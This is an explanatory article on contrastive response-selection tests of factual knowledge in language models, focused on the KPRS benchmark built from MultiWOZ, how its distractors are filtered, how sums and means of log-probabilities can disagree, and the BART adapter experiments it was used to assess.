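# Contrastive response-selection tests of the facts stored in language models

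## What the test asks and how a model's choice is scored

A contrastive response-selection test checks whether a language model scores a true reply higher than a false one when the two differ only in a single fact. The tester supplies a conversation and both replies, and the model scores each reply without generating any text. The result is the percentage of pairs, out of hundreds or thousands, in which the true reply scores higher.

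A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces the program cuts text into. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name, a phone number or a postcode breaks into several. Training on large quantities of text sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, and stores a good deal of factual information in them. Parametric knowledge is the usual name for the facts a model can use from its weights without looking anything up.

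The best-defined test of this kind is KPRS (Knowledge Probing using Response Selection). Emelin, Bonadiman and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Language Models for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, for systems that help a user complete a task in conversation, such as booking a hotel or a train. These systems normally look up details in a knowledge base, a structured table of entities and their attributes. The entry for one restaurant, Pizza Hut City Centre, lists its area (centre), food (Italian), price range (cheap), postcode and phone number. Ordinary training text is unlikely to contain much of this information. To avoid the lookup, Emelin and colleagues attached networks to BART, a pretrained language model, and trained them on the contents of four small knowledge bases. They then used KPRS to test whether the combined model could retrieve what it had learned.

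One of their sample pairs turns on free WiFi. The false reply, or distractor response, puts forward the Alexander Bed and Breakfast as a place with free WiFi, and the entry for that hotel contradicts it. The true reply, or reference response, agrees with the knowledge base. Reduced to its simplest form, the choice is between these two sentences:

- The Alexander Bed and Breakfast does not have free WiFi.
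- The Alexander Bed and Breakfast has free WiFi.

Both are good English and both would suit a conversation about where to stay. In principle only the hotel's entry decides between them.

### Why fill-in-the-blank tests were not enough

The established way to look for facts in a model was to remove a word from a sentence and see whether the model restored it. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how high the model ranked the right word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000. They called the collection LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. The largest version of BERT, which was trained to restore hidden words, ranked the right word first for 32.3 per cent of the facts in the biggest part of the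 collection, in the top ten for around 60 per cent, and in the top hundred for 80 per cent. The share of facts BERT "knew" therefore depended heavily on how high the right word had to rank.

Several features of this design fit a hotel database badly. LAMA accepts only single-token answers, because scoring longer ones would have required extra settings, such as length normalisation, that obscure the measurement. This rules out most phone numbers and hotel names. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) point out in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* that the format also underestimates models that read strictly from left to right, because they cannot use the words after a gap, as "___ and Tokyo are twin cities" requires.

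A model can also be marked wrong for preferring a near-synonym of the listed answer. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT gave "dogs" a log-probability of −0.3 and the listed answer, "dog", −2.4, which counts as a miss. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) describes the general problem as surface form competition, in which the probability of one answer spreads over its different spellings.

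A forced choice removes some of this, but not all. BERT gets the bulldog right when the choice is between "dog" and "cattle" (−4.3). But when Petroni and colleagues tested the party membership of the politician Gordon Scholes, BERT ranked "Labour" first at −1.3, while the listed answer, "Labor", scored −2.9, behind "Green" at −2.4. A pair that set "Labor" against "Green" would count as an error, although BERT's top answer was the right party under another spelling.

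Choosing between two answers is also much easier than choosing from LAMA's whole vocabulary, because a random guess is right once in two tries instead of once in 21,000. Some researchers have tried an intermediate method, which *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of the field by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), describes as typed querying. If the answer is a country, for example, the model chooses only among countries. KPRS narrows the choice further, to the correct answer and one distractor.

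Petroni and colleagues regarded LAMA scores as a lower bound on the facts a model stores, since better wording of the sentence might have drawn out more. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, gave reasons to doubt this for later work that tuned the wording on other facts of the same kind. They fitted two simple classifiers to such facts without using a language model. One always gave the most common answer for each type of fact and scored 17.3 per cent on LAMA. The other used the words in the subject's name and scored 24.6 per cent overall and 62 per cent on manufacturers, where the name can contain the answer, as in "BMW M Coupe". A model can therefore get some answers right without storing the fact being tested. This doubt is stronger for paired replies, because guessing alone scores about 50 per cent.

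### From token probabilities to a percentage

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms. Let c be the conversation so far and r a reply of n tokens, r₁ to rₙ. The summed log-probability is

log P(r | c) = log p(r₁ | c) + log p(r₂ | c, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

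Every term is zero or negative, so it is easier to drop the minus sign. Information theorists call the result surprisal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A token with a probability of about 61 per cent has a surprisal of 0.5 nats, and one with a probability of 5 per cent has a surprisal of 3 nats.

The length-normalised score divides the sum by the number of tokens:

mean log-probability = (1/n) · log P(r | c)

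Perplexity is another way to write this mean:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · log P(r | c))

Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability per token. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of facts that models hold without expressing them, scores answers in two ways, by the product of their token probabilities and by the length-normalised form of that product. The normalised score is one divided by the perplexity, so ranking answers from highest to lowest score gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest perplexity.

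Emelin and colleagues compare perplexities. If N is the number of pairs and c is now the number in which the reference response has the lower perplexity, then

response selection accuracy = c / N

Random choice scores 50 per cent. The measure ignores the margin, so a pair decided by a hundredth of a nat counts as much as one decided by five. It also tests only one of the possible errors per item. A model may score the correct reply above that one distractor and still rank a dozen other wrong hotels above the right one. Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of a correct and a plausible incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. With one correct reply and one distractor, that share can only be 0 or 1, and response selection accuracy is its average over the items.

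Running the test requires access to these probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) concludes that questioning the model does not replace measuring them. For grammar, it compares the probabilities of the sentences themselves with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when the model is asked whether each is a good sentence of English.

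### What cancels when two replies share their words

Suppose that both replies begin with the same opening s, continue with a value v that differs between them, and finish with the same words t. For a model that works from left to right, the summed score splits into three parts:

log P(s, v, t | c) = log P(s | c) + log P(v | c, s) + log P(t | c, s, v)

The model has not yet met the changed value when it scores the opening, so log P(s | c) is the same number for both replies. Subtract the distractor's score from the reference's and it disappears:

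difference = [log P(v_ref | c, s) − log P(v_dis | c, s)] + [log P(t | c, s, v_ref) − log P(t | c, s, v_dis)]

The first bracket compares the two replies at the changed value. The second is the effect of that value on the words after it. If the value ends the reply, only the first bracket remains. BART's decoder, which produces the reply, works from left to right, so the derivation holds for KPRS as long as both replies have the same tokens up to the point of change.

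Studies of grammar use the first bracket directly. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) divides a pair such as "The teacher is good" and "The teacher are good" into a shared condition, "The teacher", and a target, and scores only the target. But a test can also depend entirely on the second bracket. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) give the pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". "Most" is an acceptable first word, and the error appears only at "ever", so they scored complete sentences.

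If a distractor changes a restaurant's name near the start of a reply and the correct address follows, the score of the name mainly reflects how expected that name is in the conversation. The score of the address reflects how strongly the model links it to the restaurant. A well-known name can score so much higher than the alternative that the difference outweighs the evidence from the address.

### When the sum and the mean disagree

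This cancellation no longer holds when the totals are divided by different lengths. Suppose the opening has ten tokens with a loss of 0.5 nats each, or 5.0 in total. Value A adds two tokens with a combined loss of 3.0 nats, and value B adds four tokens with a combined loss of 3.2 nats. Both responses end after the value.

| Reply ending in | Tokens | Total cost (nats) | Mean cost (nats per token) | Perplexity |
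|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value A | 12 | 8.0 | 0.667 | 1.95 |
| Value B | 14 | 8.2 | 0.586 | 1.80 |

A scores higher by the sum, since the model gives it about 1.22 times the probability of B, but B scores higher by the mean. If A is the true value, a tester who compares sums records a success and a tester who compares perplexities records a failure, even though the model and its probabilities are the same.

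B gains because its two extra tokens raise the total by only 0.2 nats, or 0.1 each, far below the average of the rest. This often happens with long names. Once "Alexander Bed and" is in place, "Breakfast" adds almost nothing to the total. The opening also affects the mean, although it contains nothing about the fact. If the same two values follow a hundred tokens that add 0.01 nats each, the mean favors A again (0.0392 against 0.0404).

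*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of how small models learn English verb agreement, included some verbs whose singular form took two tokens and whose plural took one. After the early stages of training, the mean score always favoured the two-token singular, whatever the subject, so the normalised result reflected how the words were split into tokens more than it reflected grammar. Summing the token log-probabilities instead tends to favour shorter replies, because each extra token lowers the total.

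*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for scoring models on multiple-choice questions, compares three remedies: dividing the score by the number of tokens, dividing it by the number of characters, and correcting for how probable the answer is without the question. It found that the best choice varies by task. Dividing by tokens has a further drawback when the models being compared split text differently. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) avoided it because the scores would have depended on each model's tokenisation, whereas the summed probability does not.

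That last worry is small for KPRS, because all the models that Emelin and colleagues compare are versions of BART. The bias within a pair is harder to dismiss. Changing one digit of a phone number often leaves the token count unchanged, in which case the sum and the mean must rank the two responses the same way. But replacing one hotel's name with another's frequently changes the token count, and then the two rankings can differ.

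### Where the format comes from

The use of contrasting pairs came from linguistics. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) gave a language model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probability of "are" with that of "is". The model chose the wrong verb form in only 6.78 per cent of cases overall, but it did worse than chance on the hardest cases, where several nouns that differed in number from the subject came between it and the verb. A crude rule was enough to get most sentences right, and any test that reports only one average can hide failures on the harder ones.

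Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain that the pairing is necessary because a sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar, and two closely matched sentences share most of their meaning. In their tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were no longer matched. This implies that for facts, too, no fixed level of probability shows that a model knows a reply is correct, so the reply has to be compared with a closely matched alternative.

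Work on machine translation brought the method closer to testing meaning. In *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, Sennrich (2016) made about 97,000 pairs of German translations, each with one correct version and one containing a single planted error, and counted how often a system scored the correct one higher. Many of the errors were grammatical, but some reversed the meaning, as when "unsicher" (uncertain) became "sicher" (certain). Those pairs are similar to the WiFi pair. Sennrich, too, divided scores by length.

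The task of choosing a reply comes from dialogue research. In *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2015), a system had to pick the real next message in a technical-support chat from a list that also contained messages taken at random from other chats. *Multi-Granularity Representations of Dialog* (2019) did the same with MultiWOZ, a collection of tourist-information conversations that KPRS also uses, and offered 20 candidates for each conversation. Most random candidates are easy to rule out because they differ from the true reply in topic, but in a narrow field some may closely resemble it, as *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) notes. KPRS keeps the task but replaces the random candidates with a single altered copy of the true reply.

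### Stored, reachable, said

Saying that a model knows a fact can mean at least three things: the fact is stored in its weights, the model can retrieve it in the present context, or the model will output it. In practice, these do not always occur together.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which went from the answer back to the subject. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without intermediate reasoning. Context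 close to the training text elicited facts that ordinary questions did not.

A model can also have access to a fact and still fail to state it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and supplied the first token of the right answer. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers, while a random first token made performance worse. Because the cue gives away part of the answer, as they acknowledge, they also compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same type and prior probability. Models continued the correct openings more confidently, even when they would almost never have produced those openings unaided.

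A paired test doesn't show what a model would write, because the most probable reply may be neither of the two on offer. Sennrich reports a system that ranked a German sentence with the wrong verb form, "hatten", above the reference with "hatte" (scores of 0.507 and 0.551, where lower is better). When the same system generated its own sentence, it produced a different one with the correct verb form and a score of 0.046.

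Emelin and colleagues tested separately whether the model had stored the facts, whether it could access them in conversation, and what it would say. To test storage, they hid one attribute in a sentence of the form used in training and checked whether the model restored it. They used KPRS to test access, since a correct choice between two conversational replies is evidence that the model can access the facts. For the third test, they had the model write replies freely. A correct choice in KPRS is evidence of storage only to the extent that nothing else in the two replies, such as a more familiar name or a more probable string of tokens, could have led the model to choose it. A wrong choice doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because the same influences can outweigh a fact that the weights do contain.

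## How the paired responses are built and filtered

Whether a KPRS pair tests the fact or something else in the wording depends on how the false reply was made. Emelin and colleagues took replies from recorded conversations, replaced a value in each with one from the knowledge base, and applied two controls to the replacements. The plausibility filter keeps a distractor only if BART-Large, the version of BART they built on, assigns it a higher probability than the true reply. The exclusion rule discards a distractor that the user could have accepted as a correct answer. Both controls make the pairs better evidence about stored facts, but they also have side effects on the score.

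### From a recorded conversation to a pair

The conversations come from MultiWOZ, which contains more than 10,000 dialogues set in Cambridge. Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) describe in *MultiWOZ 2.2* how crowdworkers wrote them, working in pairs. One worker played a visitor with a set goal, and the other played the system. After each message from the visitor, the second worker recorded what the visitor had asked for so far (the dialogue state). The software then displayed the matching database entries, and the worker used them to write a reply. A person therefore wrote the true reply in each KPRS pair after looking up the fact.

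Emelin and colleagues searched the development and test portions of MultiWOZ 2.2 for system replies that mention an entity from the knowledge base or one of its attributes. For each reply, they kept the dialogue up to that point, including the dialogue state, and made an altered copy of the reply. MultiWOZ covers eight domains, but they dropped the databases with missing information, which left restaurants, hotels, attractions and trains.

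Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on true replies from the training portion before the test. This could have taught the models the tested facts, since a model trained on enough conversations about Cambridge restaurants may learn which ones are Italian. To prevent this, their published code includes a script that removes training samples containing any entity from the development or test samples. The remaining samples can teach a model the style of the replies, but it has to get the facts about the tested entities elsewhere.

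The change itself depends on the kind of value:

| Value in the reply | Change | Illustration | Controls described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | One random digit | 01223323737 → 01223323787 | None |
| Integer, such as a ticket price | A small step up or down | 17 pounds → 16 pounds | None |
| Other values, such as a name or an area | Another value from the knowledge base | Pizza Hut City Centre → Curry Prince | Plausibility filter and exclusion rule |

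Separate rules make sense because users treat these values differently. *MultiWOZ* (2018), the paper that introduced the collection, distinguishes attributes that users search by, such as area and price range, from those they ask about once they have found a place, such as a phone number. Many restaurants share an area, so a reply that names a different one may also be good, but each restaurant has only one phone number in the database, so any other number is wrong.

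Taking the wrong number from another entry would still have been risky. A table of Cambridge restaurants on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face contains the same Pizza Hut City Centre entry that Emelin and colleagues print, and it lists the same number for the branches in Cherry Hinton and Fen Ditton. Swapping one branch's number for another's would have produced two identical replies, a problem that changing a digit avoids.

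Changing one digit of a phone number can itself reveal which response is wrong. The first 100 entries in the table include 97 phone numbers, and 92 of them begin with 01223, the Cambridge area code. If each of the eleven digits is equally likely to change, five changes in eleven fall in the area code, and a model can reject the result without knowing anything about the restaurant. A model that always did so, and guessed when the change fell elsewhere, would choose correctly in 8 phone pairs out of 11, or 73 per cent. A changed ticket price provides less of a clue, so a model that lacks the fact should be right about half the time.

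### The plausibility filter

A random replacement can produce a reply that a model rejects as implausible or irrelevant, even if the model hasn't learned the right answer. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which turns open questions into multiple-choice ones, raises this concern about wrong answers borrowed from other questions. It used a large language model to write more convincing wrong answers.

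Emelin and colleagues instead kept sampling values from the knowledge base until the altered reply met their conditions, one of which compares perplexities. If r is the reference response, d a candidate distractor and q the unmodified BART-Large, the candidate survives only if

perplexity_q(d) < perplexity_q(r)

BART-Large therefore assigns the false reply lower perplexity in every filtered pair. If a model built on BART-Large assigns the true reply lower perplexity under the same conditions, its later training must have caused the reversal. This filter is stricter than the one in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023), which also admits false sentences whose log-probability per token is up to 0.2 below that of the true one.

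The condition is harder to meet for some true values than for others. Few restaurants in Cambridge have a name as familiar as Pizza Hut, so most candidates would probably fail against it, while they should pass easily against Kohinoor or Panahar. A price range has only two alternatives, and both may fail. Emelin and colleagues do not explain what they did with a reply when no candidate passed. If they dropped it, KPRS contains fewer of the facts that are already probable under BART-Large and a larger share of the improbable ones. Long names with predictable endings have the same advantage in the filter as in the scoring.

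### The bias against BART-Large and its relatives

The filter keeps only pairs that BART-Large gets wrong, so the unmodified model would score zero on them if tested with the same scoring method. Its overall score would then depend entirely on the pairs that did not go through the filter. For example, if 80 per cent of the pairs had gone through the filter and the model got half of the others right, it would score 10 per cent overall. Emelin and colleagues do not say what proportion actually went through the filter.

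Models that resemble BART-Large have a milder form of the same problem. With only two replies on offer, a model that disagrees with BART-Large on a filtered pair must be choosing the reference. So if a model agrees with BART-Large on a share g of these pairs,

accuracy on filtered pairs = 1 − g

A model with no knowledge of the database and no resemblance to BART-Large would agree with it on about half the pairs and score about 50 per cent. A model very similar to BART-Large that agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs would score 20 per cent, even if it had stored just as many facts about Cambridge. A model without the facts can therefore no longer be expected to score 50 per cent on KPRS, although random guessing still does.

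Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this kind of bias for a different filter. They used four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two of multiple-choice commonsense questions. For each of 18 pretrained models, including BART-Large, they trained many weak classifiers on the model's internal representations and removed the easy items, meaning those the classifiers usually got right. They then tested fully fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

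Filtering lowered the scores of nearly every model. On one of the inference datasets, most models had scored between 80 and 90 per cent, but none scored above 45 after filtering with the strongest model. The model used for filtering was affected most. Its fine-tuned version dropped in the ranking in almost every case, usually by several places, and never rose. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in a dataset of items that people had written to make RoBERTa-Large fail. When they fine-tuned that model afresh on other data, it scored markedly below chance on those items.

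Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it, which for KPRS is BART-Large. In their experiments, separate fine-tuning did not remove the filtering model's disadvantage. The effect should have the same direction in KPRS, but its size may differ because their main filter removed easy items, whereas the KPRS filter picks a wrong answer that BART-Large scores higher.

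The bias does little harm within the original study, because all the models have much the same handicap. It matters more to anyone who runs KPRS on another family of models. An unrelated model could outscore a version of BART that had stored more of the database, because the filter had not selected distractors against the unrelated model.

The filter also leaves a pattern that a trained classifier could exploit. In every pair that passes the filter, the reference has the higher perplexity under BART-Large, so a program that always chose the higher-perplexity reply would be right every time without using any factual knowledge. Emelin and colleagues avoid teaching their models this pattern by fine-tuning them only on true replies, not on pairs.

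### Whether the filter reads the dialogue

It is unclear whether BART-Large received the dialogue when it scored the candidates. Emelin and colleagues refer only to "sentence-level perplexity" and, in the notes they published with their code, to "high-likelihood distractor items" from the databases.

If the filter scored replies without the preceding dialogue, it would tend to pick names that are common in general text, such as those of restaurant chains. The test includes the dialogue, which can reverse the ranking of the two replies. Once a user has asked to book the University Arms Hotel, that name becomes much more probable in the next reply, and even the unmodified BART-Large may rank the pair correctly. Emelin and colleagues describe no rule against replies that repeat a name from earlier in the conversation, so a model could choose the reference in those cases by copying the name.

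If the filter took the dialogue as input, it would pick values that suit the user's request. The pairs would then be harder, and the unmodified model would fail all the filtered pairs in the test as well.

After fine-tuning on true replies, BART-Large without the database chooses correctly in more than 70 per cent of pairs in every domain. This result is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because it has several possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have reversed many of the original preferences, but the dialogue could also have reversed them if the filter ignored it. A large share of the pairs may also never have gone through the filter.

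### Ruling out a second correct answer

A reply can also be plausible because it is right. Zhang (2019), in *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*, calls conversation "one-to-many", meaning that the same dialogue can have several appropriate replies. Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020), in *Where is the context?*, tested how far this applies to MultiWOZ by building a program that memorised which kind of system action followed each sequence of up to ten earlier events. Even on the data it had memorised, the program reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.84, because identical histories led to different actions. With several restaurants available, a worker might recommend one, list them all or ask for more details. To get a perfect score, Mosig and colleagues had to simplify the labels and cut the number of dialogues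 from 8,534 to 1,691.

Pairs that differ in a single value avoid this ambiguity, since both replies recommend, list or ask in the same way. The choice of restaurant can still be ambiguous, a problem Mosig and colleagues had set aside by ignoring names. The exclusion rule addresses it by requiring that the original value and its replacement share no attribute mentioned in the dialogue. If the user has asked only for Italian food and the reply names an Italian restaurant, the distractor must be a restaurant that serves something else.

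Of the first 100 restaurants in the table on Hugging Face, 13 are Italian. Suppose the user asks for Italian food and the true reply recommends Pizza Hut City Centre. A replacement chosen at random from the other 99 restaurants would have a 12 in 99 chance of also being Italian, in which case the "false" reply would suit the user as well as the true one. A model that gave the "false" reply the lower perplexity would then lose a point for an acceptable answer. The exclusion rule removes the other 12 Italian restaurants and leaves 87 candidates, of which 86 serve other food and one has no cuisine listed.

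The rule's exact wording matters when the user asks for more than one attribute. Three restaurants in the table are cheap, Italian and in the centre: Pizza Hut City Centre, Ask and Zizzi. If a user asks for all three attributes, a strict reading of the rule requires a distractor to differ from the request on every one, while a loose reading requires it to differ on at least one.

| Candidate | Food | Price | Area | Suits the user | Allowed on strict reading | Allowed on loose reading |
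|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Italian | Cheap | Centre | Yes | No | No |
| Da Vinci Pizzeria | Italian | Cheap | North | No | No | Yes |
| Charlie Chan | Chinese | Cheap | Centre | No | No | Yes |
| Curry Prince | Indian | Moderate | East | No | Yes | Yes |

The loose reading leaves 97 of the 99 possible replacements, and the strict one leaves 29. Emelin and colleagues' wording suggests the strict reading, which is also safer. Curry Prince conflicts with the request on three attributes, so it is still a wrong answer if the program misses one of them.

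But this also makes the pair easier. A model can rule out Curry Prince if it has stored any one of three facts, and it needs none of them if the word "curry" is enough. To rule out Da Vinci Pizzeria, it would need to have stored that the restaurant is in the north. Such near misses are the best test of whether a particular fact is in the weights, but a strict exclusion rule removes them.

### What the exclusion rule can miss

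Emelin and colleagues applied the rule with string-matching heuristics, which are difficult to apply to MultiWOZ. Zang and colleagues found that 21.0 per cent of the values listed for version 2.1 had no exact match in the database. Among the hotel names, 51 per cent had the same meaning as another name on the list, such as "a and b guesthouse" and "a and b guest house". Workers also misspelt names and wrote the same time as "18:00", "6 pm" or "evening at 6". For version 2.2, Zang and colleagues marked where such values occur in the text but tried to leave the conversations as the workers typed them.

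When a match fails, a valid answer can get through. If a user asks for somewhere affordable and the program looks for "cheap", it may miss the mention of price. It could then replace one cheap restaurant with another.

Time limits are harder to handle because more than one time can satisfy them. One user in MultiWOZ wants to leave after 5:45 PM. Suppose the true reply offers a train at 18:15, without giving its number, and the distractor offers one at 19:15. If both trains run, both replies are correct, yet neither time matches what the user typed. Emelin and colleagues list departure times among the values that can differ within a pair, but they do not describe a check for such cases.

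The database's categories can also produce bad distractors. The restaurant table lists The Cow Pizza Kitchen and Bar as a gastropub, so the exclusion rule would allow it as a distractor for a user who wants Italian food, although many such users would be happy with the suggestion. The word "pizza" also makes the name more probable after a request for Italian food, so a plausibility filter that used the dialogue as context would favour it.

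In this way the filter can increase the proportion of mistakes left by the exclusion rule. Suppose 2 per cent of the candidates left by that rule are acceptable answers, and 60 per cent of these pass the perplexity condition, against 30 per cent of the rest. Acceptable answers then make up 3.9 per cent of the remaining pairs, almost twice their original share. Phang and colleagues found a similar tendency in the two inference datasets, where five people had labelled each item. When the filter used a stronger model, the labellers had agreed less about the items that remained.

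Partly valid answers can greatly affect such scores. For *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, people marked in advance some wrong answers as partly valid. In an analysis of 346 questions, these answers received a higher probability than the true one about two-thirds of the time.

Some newer methods use a language model to check validity. *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) produces wrong answers for fill-in-the-blank questions. It first removes ungrammatical candidates with a rule-based checker, then discards any that GPT-4o mini judges could be correct. A language model can recognise that "affordable" means "cheap", but it can also make mistakes, and it would need to be given the entries of a small private database to check answers about it.

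People could also read a sample of the pairs and count how many contain two correct answers. Emelin and colleagues' published code includes a script that draws samples for manual quality control, but their paper reports no results from such a check.

Errors in the dialogue state can also affect the pairs, because the models receive the state along with the conversation. In an example from Zang and colleagues, a user asks for a moderately priced British restaurant, and the state in version 2.1 already contains the name One Seven, which the system proposes only in its next message. In KPRS, an error like this would give the model the name in the reference response. Zang and colleagues corrected many such errors, changing 17.3 per cent of the states in the development portion and 17.6 per cent in the test portion. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) report in *MultiWOZ 2.4* that many wrong and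 inconsistent annotations still remained in versions 2.1 to 2.3. They corrected the development and test portions again, which are the two that KPRS uses.

### Size and coverage

Emelin and colleagues report that KPRS contains 3,055 pairs, from 831 dialogues and 1,997 dialogue contexts, but their subtotals of 1,711 single-domain and 1,324 multi-domain pairs add up to 3,035. Their reported averages of 3.65 pairs per dialogue and 1.52 per context also fit 3,035, whereas 3,055 would give 3.68 and 1.53. The larger total is probably a misprint, and the difference of 20 pairs is too small to affect the results.

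Several pairs come from the same dialogue, which can make scores less certain. If all 3,035 pairs were independent, a score of 80 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. If a model always got the pairs from a dialogue all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 2.7 points. Scores for a single domain are even less certain because they are based on fewer pairs. The 1,711 single-domain pairs average about 428 per domain, which gives a margin of 3.8 points even if the pairs are independent.

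The pairs cover only a small part of the databases, and the coverage is uneven. Emelin and colleagues count 1,540 facts about restaurants, 594 about hotels, 1,106 about attractions and 39,592 about trains. The tested facts are not a random sample, because each had to come up in conversation and, unless it was a phone number or an integer, the database had to contain a false alternative to which BART-Large assigned a higher probability.

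Emelin and colleagues write that KPRS "should not be regarded as a stand-alone evaluation task". They present it as a probe that does not test reasoning with the stored facts, such as counting the cars in a given price range. Another reason not to use KPRS alone is that its filter lowers the scores of models close to BART-Large, while area codes and revealing names in the pairs can raise the score of any model. A KPRS percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a knowledge-free baseline, the score of a comparable model not trained on the facts.

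## Experiments that put known facts into a model

The most direct way to get a knowledge-free baseline is to train the facts into a model oneself. A researcher who does this knows what the training text contained, can keep a copy of the model without that training for comparison, and can check separately whether the training worked. Petroni and colleagues could do none of this when they tested BERT on where Dante was born. BERT's training text presumably contained the answer, but they had no second BERT trained on the same text without it.

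Choosing a model's training text does not fully determine what its weights store. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether training on invented facts has worked requires much the same methods as checking what any other model believes. Emelin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring storage with one test and access with another.

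### How the facts went into BART

Emelin and colleagues stored each of the four databases in its own pair of adapters, which are small trainable networks added to a pretrained model. They placed one adapter after the last layer of BART's encoder, which reads the input, and the other after the last layer of its decoder, which writes the output. If a restaurant changes its prices, the system's owner can update the model by retraining only the restaurant adapters.

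A database entry doesn't look like the text BART was trained on, so Emelin and colleagues used hand-written templates to turn each entry into sentences. The templates produced short sentences that give one attribute each, such as the postcode of Pizza Hut City Centre, and a longer passage that gives the whole entry. The researchers then masked one attribute at a time and trained the adapters to restore it, keeping BART's own weights frozen. They never masked the name, because a sentence such as "___ serves Indian food" has many correct completions. The adapters were therefore never trained to identify a restaurant from its attributes.

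Emelin and colleagues next froze the adapters and trained BART on actual replies from recorded conversations, so that it could learn to use the information stored in the adapters. At every token, a small function of BART's internal state sets how much weight BART and the adapter each receive. They tried one version that combines the logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) and another that combines the hidden states (the internal numbers from which BART computes those scores).

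They compared these models with three others. The first, plain BART, had the same dialogue training but no adapters. The second, Seq-BART, also had no adapters, but they trained all of its weights on the database sentences before the dialogue training. The third had randomly initialized adapters that had not been trained on the database, to test whether the extra parameters alone made a difference.

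### What the adapters could restore

Memorisation accuracy, the share of masked attributes the model restored correctly, was 98.1 per cent for restaurants, 98.2 for hotels, 97.6 for attractions and 93.2 for trains. The model was tested on the same sentences it was trained on. This is reasonable for checking storage, but it shows only that the model can recover the facts in the wording it was trained on.

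The number of facts behind these percentages is probably smaller than it looks. The counts for restaurants (1,540), attractions (1,106) and trains (39,592) are all multiples of 14. The templates use seven attributes per entry, and masking each one once in a short sentence and once in the long passage would give 14 items per entry. If that is how the items were counted, the 1,540 restaurant facts are 770 values for 110 restaurants, each counted twice. One of the seven attributes is the type of place, which a model could usually guess in a database of restaurants. Even if the model got all of those right, it must still have restored almost 98 per cent of the other values, which include some it could not have guessed, such as phone numbers.

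Even here, wording affected the results. In a pilot experiment, adapters trained only on the short sentences restored 88.7 per cent of the facts about trains, while those trained only on the long passages restored 97.0 per cent. For restaurants, the short sentences did better, with 98.2 per cent restored against 95.8 per cent for the long passages. Emelin and colleagues used both, partly because they hoped that training on a fact in more than one form would make it easier to use elsewhere.

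### The KPRS scores

The table gives response selection accuracy in per cent. Each of the first four columns covers one domain, with only that domain's adapters active and pairs drawn only from that domain. The last column covers all four domains together.

| Model | Restaurants | Hotels | Attractions | Trains | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BART | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
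| BART with random adapters | 70.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 79.6 | – |
| Seq-BART | 71.5 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Separate adapters, logits combined | 81.5 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 94.3 | 78.2 |
| Separate adapters, hidden states combined | 81.3 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 94.0 | 78.4 |
| One mixed adapter, logits combined | – | – | – | – | 83.0 |
| One mixed adapter, hidden states combined | – | – | – | – | 85.9 |

Within a single domain, the trained adapters scored 9 to 15 points higher than plain BART, while random adapters changed the score by −0.5 to +4.1 points. The gain over random adapters is the fairer measure of what the database training added. For hotels, that gain was at most 6.5 points, compared with 10.6 over plain BART.

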